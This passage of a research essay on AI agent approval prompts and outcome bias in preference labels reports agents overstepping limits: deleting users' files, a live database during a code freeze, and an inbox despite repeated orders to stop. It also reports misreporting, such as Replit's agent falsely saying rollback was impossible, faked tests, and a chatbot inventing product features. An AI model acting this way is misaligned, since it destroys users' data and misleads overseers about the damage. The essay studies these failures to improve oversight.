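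They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They then analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and effects. An AI agent applied these labels to all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The paper doesn't report how often the agent's labels matched the researchers' own, so small differences between categories aren't very reliable.

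Among incident and exploit reports that showed whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, 17% ended in partial loss and 23% in total loss. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a developer who looked for damage only in agents' messages would miss most of it.

### What users had permitted beforehand

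User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both problems.

The permissions varied a great deal. One person clicked "allow always" while Gemini CLI was installing a software package, and the agent deleted their documents, downloads and desktop files. A Cursor user had switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and lost 90% of the project. Another person did not read Claude Code's prompts and approved each deletion of configuration files. A fourth ran Codex in full-auto mode with a written rule that it could delete files only inside the project, but it deleted personal photos elsewhere for two days.

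A permission log could record consent in all four cases, although the Codex user had expressly ruled out what happened. Sometimes the user hadn't chosen automatic approval. In one report, a code editor extension approved every shell command although its settings required it to ask first.

Approval prompts can also leave out information the user needs, which is a different problem from approval fatigue. One Codex prompt displayed only the first of several commands that would run together. In another case, the prompt was for a setup script that looked routine but contained an attack. Someone who read every word could still have approved both. In the ask-or-act rule, the chance k that the user catches an error would be low even if they paid close attention.

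In another case on the list, a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt kept the command from running.

### The database deleted during a freeze

The 290 reports concern files, so they don't include two of the best-known incidents, in which agents deleted a database and an inbox. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

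The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so the reason for the deletion remains unclear.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduced a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, and The Stack quoted Replit's description of the rollback feature, which covers database changes. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he got the data back.

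Lemkin's judgement also changed. While rollback seemed impossible, he wrote that he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Five days after his first post about the deletion, Fortune quoted him calling the experience "good, important steps on a journey". He said that knowing how unreliable the agent's statements were would not have changed what happened, but he would have challenged its claim about the data.

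His first judgement was therefore a response to a loss that turned out not to be permanent. Anyone who collects judgements after an outcome should record what the user believed about the damage at the time, and ask again after the recovery attempt ends. Otherwise the label may reflect the agent's false report of the damage as much as the deletion itself.

Replit offered a refund and announced that it had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Tom's Hardware quoted chief executive Amjad Masad as saying the separation was meant "to prevent this categorically". It protects live data even if the agent disregards an instruction, whereas adding another prompt might not have.

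### The inbox deleted after an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to TechBriefly (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

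This time the agent started running commands to trash every message older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Screenshots that Willison describes show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and by 6:03 had sent two more orders to stop. The agent continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended all its processes.

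Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier conversation to make room for more. The condensed version no longer contained her instruction. The same thing happened in 28 of the 290 reports about files. In 38, the agent still had the instruction but disregarded it.

Preference data might teach a model to follow an instruction it can see, but not one that has disappeared from the conversation. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), attributes the deletion to an agent that ignored a safety rule. A developer who relied on that description might collect more examples of obedience when the agent needed a program that blocks deletion until the user approves it. Discussing the same incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*,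 Yan similarly points out that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox. The commands in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, and Gmail normally lets users restore them within 30 days. In the posts Willison quotes, Yue doesn't say whether she recovered anything.

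Afterwards, she told the agent that it had been deleting her emails without approval. The agent admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise was also only text in a conversation, so a later compaction could remove it.

Yue had always wanted the agent to wait for approval before deleting. The outcome only made her less confident that it would, and Goldman notes that she admitted to having been overconfident. A label of "should have asked", added after the outcome, would be correct but would add nothing to the instruction she had already given.

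### Requests for firmer limits

In some of the 290 reports, users also requested a change or made one themselves. After Cursor edited a file meant only for reference, one user asked for a way to lock files. A developer whose agents kept changing or faking tests made the test files read-only. Others asked for plain-language warnings on destructive commands, or for automatic approval that expires after a certain time, task or number of steps.

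These are only a few examples, and some of the people who made requests may not have lost anything themselves. Still, they suggest that after a mistake, people who like autonomy may want the agent to keep working on its own within limits it can't cross, rather than prompt them for every action. A survey that offers only "more autonomy" and "more questions" would miss that preference.

### Degrees of reversibility

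The expected loss from an error depends heavily on what repair would take, and "reversible or not" is too crude a description of that. There are at least four levels:

| Level | Example | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Restoring a file from a project's saved history | Usually a few minutes |
| Backup | Replacing a deleted 2,200-line program from an offline copy, as one Codex user did | Finding the copy and redoing any later work |
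| Repair by others | Getting back money sent to the wrong person | Help from the bank or the recipient |
| No repair | Exposing a password to an attacker | The owner can change it, but the attacker has already seen it |

Actions can also move between these levels. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held four workshops with 12 experts from a large technology company to classify the effects of an agent operating a phone. The researchers started with three categories: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. The participants concluded that reversibility was much more complicated than this.

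How easily an action can be undone depends partly on timing. Some messaging apps let the sender withdraw a message for only two minutes, and a customer can cancel an order more easily before the shop has sent it. Even a successful reversal may leave traces, such as a confirmation email. A label such as "sending a message is reversible" would therefore need to state how soon the user has to act and what remains afterwards.

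The same command can also be harmless or destructive, depending on the state of the computer. Programmers use "git reset --hard" to return a project to a saved version, which discards any changes not yet saved to the project's history. If everything is saved there, little or nothing is lost. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code ran the command in a folder and destroyed two days of unsaved work.

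Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user doesn't want the reset, and a prompt takes one minute. If a mistake takes two minutes to fix, the expected loss is 0.02 minutes and the prompt isn't worthwhile. If the mistake destroys two eight-hour days of work, the expected loss is 0.01 × 960 = 9.6 minutes. Even a user who caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would save an average of 1.3 minutes of work, which is more than the minute spent on the prompt.

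Users can't always see the file or program state that makes an action destructive. In one case, an agent copied 110 legal documents from a cloud folder and deleted the originals. The copies were empty placeholders, because the documents' contents hadn't been downloaded. In another, a user interrupted Claude Code while it was working in a subfolder. The interruption left the program with the wrong location, so a command to delete everything ran in the project's main folder.

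An agent can often check the state without involving the user. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one limited check when an agent can't confirm something it needs to know before the next step. Before a reset, for example, the agent could list any unsaved changes and ask the user only if it finds any.

An agent could also make the action reversible first. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The researchers tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. After each command, the agent saw a list of changed files. It noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the original files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

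The test had no human users, so it doesn't show whether they would have spotted the damage in those three cases. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long, and a list of changes in a large project would be harder to review. Keeping changes separate can't protect secrets, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. The system therefore has to ask before the agent opens a file that contains one.

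A comparison that offers only "ask first" or "delete now" omits a third option, in which the agent makes a copy and then deletes the original. A rater who picks "ask first" might be equally happy with that. Preference data for risky actions should include this option, since it can protect the user without a permission prompt.

### Agreement about effects and agreement about asking

An agent needs to know the consequences of an action before taking it, so several researchers have asked people to label those consequences in advance. Zhang and colleagues collected 250 recordings of phone actions that could have real effects, such as sending a message or changing account details, and added 1,319 examples from two existing datasets, mostly harmless browsing and searching. People then labelled the actions' effects and how much a user should be involved, from letting the agent act automatically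 to keeping direct control. The language models of the time did moderately well on some categories but tended to overestimate the actions' impact.

Separately from the experiment with standing rules, Yan measured how well people agree on such labels. Yan collected 538 agent tools from 36 software packages and selected 120 for labelling, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool can do (such as read, delete, send or spend), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

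They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .88 for the kinds of action and a Fleiss' kappa of .89 for sensitive data and outside effects (1 is perfect agreement on both measures). The three students in Pochampally's study agreed much less about whether an agent should act or ask first. The size of the gap means little because the scenarios, labellers and label options were all different. But it makes sense that people can agree that a tool deletes files and still disagree about whether it should ask them first, since one person may have backups of everything while another has the only copy of a thesis in the same folder.

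High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, either. Yan's labellers saw only each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. They didn't run the tools or inspect their code, so all three could accept the same misleading description. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so "deletes files" applies equally to a call that removes a temporary file and one that removes the thesis.

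Developers would do better to collect judgements about an action's effects separately from users' preferences about being asked first. One group could label what an action changes, who it affects and how someone could repair it, given the state of the files. Users could then say whether they would want the agent to ask before taking an action with those effects. If two users disagreed, the developer could tell whether they expected different damage or differed in how much interruption they would tolerate.

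### What damage reports can't count

Damage reports are a good source of examples for such labels, but they can't show how often agents cause damage, because users don't file reports when an agent deletes the right temporary files. The list includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 32 about Gemini, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report faults on GitHub.

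For the same reason, the reports don't show how dangerous automatic approval is. It contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Anthropic's figures for the share of Claude Code sessions that are fully auto-approved fall on either side of that, with one for new users and one for very experienced users. If 28% of all sessions were fully auto-approved, we would expect about 28% of the reports to come from them even if auto-approval added no risk. The comparison is rough, since the reports cover 13 products and don't always describe the settings, but it shows why the 80 cases can't be judged without knowing how many sessions went well.

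Larger collections of incidents have similar gaps. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 failures from two public databases and found that the records rarely described consistently what the agent was allowed to do or which actions needed approval. To estimate how many cases their search had missed, they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 228 cases and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. Failures that nobody publicised would be missing from both databases.

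Reports of damage also don't show how many prompts were unnecessary. The 290 reports contain at least 20 complaints about repeated or unwanted prompts, including one about 20 to 30 prompts per task. But most of these users complained because the software had ignored a setting or an earlier approval. Users whose prompts worked as intended but wasted their time had less reason to report a fault. Training only on cases where an agent should have stopped would therefore favour an agent that stops too often.

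Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe the opposite gap in tests of language models. They argue that while existing benchmarks measure how often models refuse safe requests, nothing systematically measures how often models proceed when they shouldn't. Combining these benchmarks with damage reports wouldn't solve the problem, because the two cover different situations.

Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with rare diseases, and often use case-control studies, which compare patients with similar healthy people. With users' consent, developers could do the same. For each report of a harmful deletion, they could select several sessions in which an agent ran a similar command without harm, and compare the permissions, prompts and backups. Suppose automatic approval was on in 60% of the harmful sessions and 30% of the harmless ones. The odds of automatic approval would be 0.6/0.4 =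 1.5 in the harmful sessions and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 in the harmless ones, a ratio of 3.5. That would be much better evidence of a risk than the 80 reports alone, although users who choose automatic approval may also attempt riskier tasks. The harmless sessions would also show how many prompts people had answered when nothing was wrong.

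## The same choice judged before and after its result

A user whose agent has just deleted the wrong files will probably say that it should have asked first. Damage reports can't show what the same person would have said if nobody had needed the files. Researchers can get closer to an answer with experiments that describe the same choice with different results and compare how people rate it. Psychologists did this with doctors and gamblers decades before AI agents existed. More recently, researchers had people rate a shopping chatbot before and after learning whether they had bought the right product.

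### Sound decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate the thinking behind risky decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Raters knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so the outcome was no reason to judge the decision differently.

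In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias, meaning that a result changes how people rate a decision even though it has no bearing on the decision's quality. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many repeated the answer they remembered giving earlier, which probably narrowed the gap.

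A patient's death might still make people suspect that the doctor had missed something. The third experiment therefore used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices such as a man's decision to give up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of this decision was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The result of the option he hadn't chosen also affected the ratings. When the man took the certain $200, ratings of his decision averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Users might likewise think less of an agent's prompt once they learn that the action would have been harmless.

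The fifth experiment most closely resembles the decision to trust an agent. In it, 111 students imagined that another student would choose twice between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 for a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The students said whether they would let this person make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5. They answered once before hearing about the first two choices, and again after learning that both had won or both had lost.

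| Result of both draws | More willing to let the other student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Most people didn't change their answer after learning the result, but those who did mostly became more willing to let a student decide after a lucky win and less willing after an unlucky loss. In half of the cases, the student who lost had chosen better than the one who won. Both had started with the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one, but the loser switched after drawing a black card, which makes sense, and the winner switched after a red one, which doesn't. Even so, 12 of the 29 people who read about this loser became less willing to let that student decide, and only three became more willing.

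*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in a much larger study, which repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, on the original scale from −3 to 3. A failure lowered the rating by 1.36 points if the doctor had decided and by 0.86 if the patient had. An agent, like the doctor, makes choices for someone else, so the larger drop may be the better guide, although the study covered only one operation. Ratings also varied more after a failure (a standard deviation of 1.47, compared with 0.81 after a success), so labels that developers collect after mistakes may be less consistent as well as harsher.

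People differ on whether results should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said that results should not affect the rating. In the replication, only 44 people leaned towards ignoring results, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that results should definitely count. Yet even those 44 rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success, so telling people to ignore the result probably won't be enough. It may help to draw their attention to the decision-maker's intentions, which reduced outcome bias in a 2016 study cited by Aiyer and colleagues.

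Neither study had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result. The gap between ratings after success and after failure could therefore come from extra credit for good luck, extra blame for bad luck, or both.

### What people learn when a machine fails

Baron and Hershey designed their study so that the result of a decision gave no information about its quality. But they accept that a result is often good evidence of quality, especially when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Users usually don't know what an agent knew when it acted.

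Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent is careful and errs 2% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is careless and errs 10% of the time. After one error, the probability that it is careless rises to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 56%

One correct action would lower it only from 20% to 19%. So someone who becomes much more cautious after one failure but barely relaxes after one success may be reasoning well. If a log shows that the agent checked everything it could, the user already knows it was careful, and the failure should count for much less.

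People can also draw the wrong lesson. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model also made predictions for these students. One group practised on 15 students and compared its own predictions with the true results, another saw only the model's predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

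The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. But people who had seen its predictions, and therefore its mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In the fourth study the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole reason. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter in a course text, re-runs the analysis of the largest study on the original data. This can check the calculations but adds no participants.

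In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier results if people begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. That would resemble the user who wants an agent to act on its own until something goes wrong, although the experiments used different people and tasks.

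Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer one reason for the loss of confidence. In seven preregistered studies, they found that people assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and so avoid those that err. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion. But the assumption is sometimes right for agents. Summer Yue's agent promised not to trash more email, but the next compaction could erase that promise.

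Giving up on a forecasting model is also more drastic than asking an agent for more prompts. Participants in the 2015 experiment had to use one forecaster for all ten students. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up with three studies, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some users who ask for prompts after a mistake may want a way to correct the agent, and might be just as happy with an undo button.

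### A chatbot rated before and after the purchase

The timing of a judgement matters to developers because a model learns to produce whatever earns a good rating at the moment people give it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had decided what to buy and learned more about the result. Double-turn labels, by contrast, are given after the model's next reply but before anyone has acted on it. A language model played the customer and supplied all the training ratings.

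The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features only the chatbot could see. They asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

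The researchers also scored how well each person had done. The score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,800 when a suitable television was available for $1,500 would score 0.83.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
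|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led to much worse purchases. That chatbot's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the scores for the purchases. In one example, another model that learned from immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Customers could not notice this until the product arrived.

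This is strong evidence that early ratings can be badly wrong, but customers giving the later ratings had information that an outcome doesn't always provide. The chatbot could see the product's true features, so a disappointing purchase could show that it had misled the customer, whereas the patient's death in the bypass case was no evidence about the doctor. Liang and colleagues didn't test an honest chatbot whose sensible advice turned out badly by chance, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 could include some outcome bias as well as justified anger.

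The training data included products with a feature marked "not specified". If a chatbot says it doesn't know a product's resolution, and the customer takes the risk of buying it and is disappointed, a hindsight rating could penalize the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for waiting. They assume that a choice brings some benefit r at each later step, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If a rater sees only the first N steps after the conversation, their comparison of two choices can be wrong by at most

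γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the limit is 9.0 when N is 0, 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. A rater who sees more of the aftermath therefore judges more accurately, if they respond only to the total benefit. The proof assumes there is no outcome bias.

Averaging over many outcomes partly protects against bad luck. If a deletion goes wrong 2% of the time, about 2% of the simulated results will be bad, and the other 98% will count in the agent's favour. But averaging can't correct raters' overreaction to a mistake. Suppose a mistake takes 40 minutes to repair and raters punish it as if it took 100. The average penalty is then 0.02 × 100 = 2 minutes instead of 0.8, and the agent learns to show one-minute prompts that aren't worth the time.

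For agents, the simulation may be the most useful part of the method, because it can produce labels without anyone losing files. It doesn't have to be very accurate either. The average score for purchases was 0.12 when Liang and colleagues had a small chatbot's own model simulate the results, 0.18 when they used a much larger simulator, and −0.71 when they trained on immediate ratings instead.

### Why a mistake might change what people want

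Suppose a user lets an agent delete batches of newsletters without asking, loses a plane ticket that was in one of the batches, and then wants a prompt before every deletion. A developer who sees only the new setting can't tell why the user changed it.

The user may have learned that errors are more likely than they thought. Suppose their earlier belief carried as much weight as having seen one error in 50 actions. Another error makes it two in 51, so the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. If an error takes 40 minutes to repair, the expected loss rises from 0.8 minutes to about 1.6, and a one-minute prompt becomes worthwhile even though the user dislikes errors and prompts exactly as much as before. After 30 more correct actions, the estimate is two in 81, the expected loss falls to just under a minute, and the prompts should stop. A user whose belief rests on 20 errors in 1,000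 actions would move only to 21 in 1,001, for an expected loss of 0.84 minutes, so they should let the agent carry on.

Or the user may have learned how large the loss is. They might have assumed that an airline would resend a ticket in minutes, then spent most of a day on the phone. If a mistake takes that long to fix, a prompt would be justified even at the old error rate of 2%.

People can also discover a wish they hadn't stated when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who sees an agent throw away a newsletter from their old school may realise that they want to look through such messages themselves. They can make the same kind of discovery when the agent does no damage. A user could read a polite and accurate reply that an agent sent to their mother and decide that they would rather write to her themselves.

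Outcome bias would lead the user to choose the same new setting without having learned anything. The user knew the odds and the repair time and accepted both, but now thinks the choice was bad because this batch happened to go wrong. Finally, people may tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a person, as the forecasting studies suggest.

More than one of these can be true at once, but each makes a prediction that the others don't share:

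| Explanation | Prediction | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Errors seem more likely | The wish for prompts fades after enough correct actions, and long-term users change less | Update the error rate, and lower it again later |
| The loss was larger than expected | People who know the repair time in advance don't change their minds | Correct the estimate of the loss |
| The user discovered a wish | The change can follow a harmless result, covers a narrow kind of action and lasts | Store the new preference |
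| Outcome bias | A bad result changes the judgement even if the user already knew the odds and the repair time | Keep the earlier judgement of the choice |
| Less tolerance for machine errors | The same mistake by a human assistant leads to fewer new checks | Show what the agent has changed since the error, and offer ways to correct it |

One interview shows how hard it is to choose between them afterwards. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One woman's agent changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. When she found out, she made its permissions read-only.

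She may have expected the agent to do it again, found the repair more trouble than she had imagined, or realised that she had never wanted it to edit her files. Her new setting fits all three. Asking whether she would let the agent edit copies would have helped, because someone who mainly dreads the repair could accept that, while someone who wants no editing would still refuse.

Users don't always set new limits after an agent makes a mistake, and they sometimes set limits for other reasons. Another participant didn't fix some of her agent's faults and said they hardly affected the relationship. A third let her agent act freely in most things but had it ask for confirmation before ordering takeaway food, and she didn't attribute this rule to a mistake.

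### Should the later judgement win?

When a user's judgements before and after a result conflict, there is a natural argument for training on the later one:

1. Training should favour the choices that work out best for users.
2. How well a choice works out depends on its consequences, which people often predict badly.
3. Someone who has seen the consequences knows everything they knew before, and more.
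4. When two judgements conflict, the better-informed one should count.
5. So the after-outcome judgement should override the earlier one.

The chatbot study supports the second premise well. The first is ambiguous, because "work out best" can refer to one occasion or to a policy. A prompt would have been better for the batch that contained the plane ticket, but an agent has to choose before it knows which batch that is. At the old error rate, prompting for every batch would take more time than occasionally repairing a mistake.

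The third premise depends on people remembering what they knew before the result. After a loss, they may forget how uncertain the situation looked. Baron and Hershey describe experiments by Fischhoff from 1975, in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that result would have seemed to others. A user who has lost a ticket may similarly feel that anyone could have foreseen it. They may also remember the forty minutes they spent on the phone to an airline but forget the time they saved because 49 prompts didn't appear.

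The fourth premise conflates information about the result with information about the choice. The user now knows more about the result, but may know nothing more about the choice. In the gambling experiment, people who knew the man had lost were no better informed about whether he should have bet.

Even if each judgement made after the result were sound, a collection of them could contain too many failures, as damage reports do. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions without asking and makes 20 errors. Users report all 20, and the developer collects judgements on one in ten of the 980 successes. The dataset then has 20 failures and 98 successes, so the error rate appears to be 17% instead of 2%. If each error takes 40 minutes to repair, the expected loss per action appears to be 6.8 minutes instead of 0.8. The developer can correct this by counting each sampled success ten times, but only if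 they know how they sampled the successes.

After a result, users are better judges of how much harm it did, what they want in future and whether the agent told them the truth. Before it, their survey answers are partly guesswork, and a customer who hasn't opened the box can't know that the chatbot lied. But knowing the result doesn't help users judge whether the agent should have asked, given what it knew at the time. A single "should have asked" label combines all these judgements, so developers should collect them separately.

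### An experiment with the result hidden, good or bad

Researchers could measure the effect of a result directly by showing similar people the same situation with different endings. They would first ask each rater how often an agent should check with them, and then put people with similar answers into sets of six. At random, each member of a set would read a different version of one story, such as this:

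"A user asked an agent to clear out old newsletters. It deleted a batch of 300 without asking."

Two of the six people would learn nothing more about the result. Two would read that nobody missed any of the messages, and two would read that the batch contained a plane ticket, which took 40 minutes to replace. One person in each pair would also learn in advance that about 2% of such batches contain something important and that a typical repair takes 40 minutes. The pair who learn nothing more about the result would provide the baseline that both studies of the bypass operation lacked.

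Everyone would answer two questions. Was the agent right to delete the batch without asking, given what it knew? What should it do with the next batch: delete it, ask a clarifying question, show an approval prompt or leave the decision to the user? Each version should have the same number of questions, because unequal numbers made Wu and colleagues' result on agent errors hard to interpret.

Suppose these percentages of raters wanted an approval prompt for the next batch (the numbers are invented):

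| | Result hidden | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds and repair time not given | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Odds and repair time given | 40% | 38% | 55% |

The bad result adds 30 points to the hidden baseline when people aren't given the odds and repair time, and 15 when they are. About half of the effect would then come from what people learned about how likely or how large the loss was. Versions that give only the odds or only the repair time could separate the two.

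The other 15 points could come from outcome bias, from raters realizing that they want to see some messages before they are sent, or from raters judging a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Asking raters whether the story made them think of messages they would want to see first would help identify the second cause. To test for the third, some raters could read about a human assistant who made the same mistake.

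Raters might also doubt the stated 2%. Baron and Hershey note that people in their own experiments may have doubted what they read about the decision-maker's knowledge. Researchers should therefore ask raters how likely an error is in the next batch. If people in the bad-result group answer 10%, they have updated their beliefs despite the stated odds, and the remaining effect isn't purely outcome bias.

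The study would need about 170 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55%. That is feasible, since the replication of the bypass case had 692 participants.

The people in the hidden group could then learn a result and answer again, which would show how much individuals change their minds. Two weeks later, everyone would answer the same questions about a new batch. If the bad-result group had returned to the hidden group's level, a developer would be wrong to store the first answers as permanent preferences. The researchers would also have to ask which agents people had used in the meantime, because the change could come from annoyance fading over time or from a lower estimate of the error rate after, say, 30 correct actions.

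A story about somebody else's plane ticket is a weak substitute for losing one's own. In a second version, people would do paid work while an agent sorted files for them, and their bonus would shrink whenever the agent made a mistake. A computer would assign the mistakes at random, so that people with good and bad results would otherwise be alike. Each prompt from the agent would interrupt their paid work. Before the final question, half of them would see a summary of how many actions had gone well and how much time they had saved. If the summary made people ask for fewer prompts, then the complaints developers collect from users who haven't seen one probably overstate how often users want an agent to stop.
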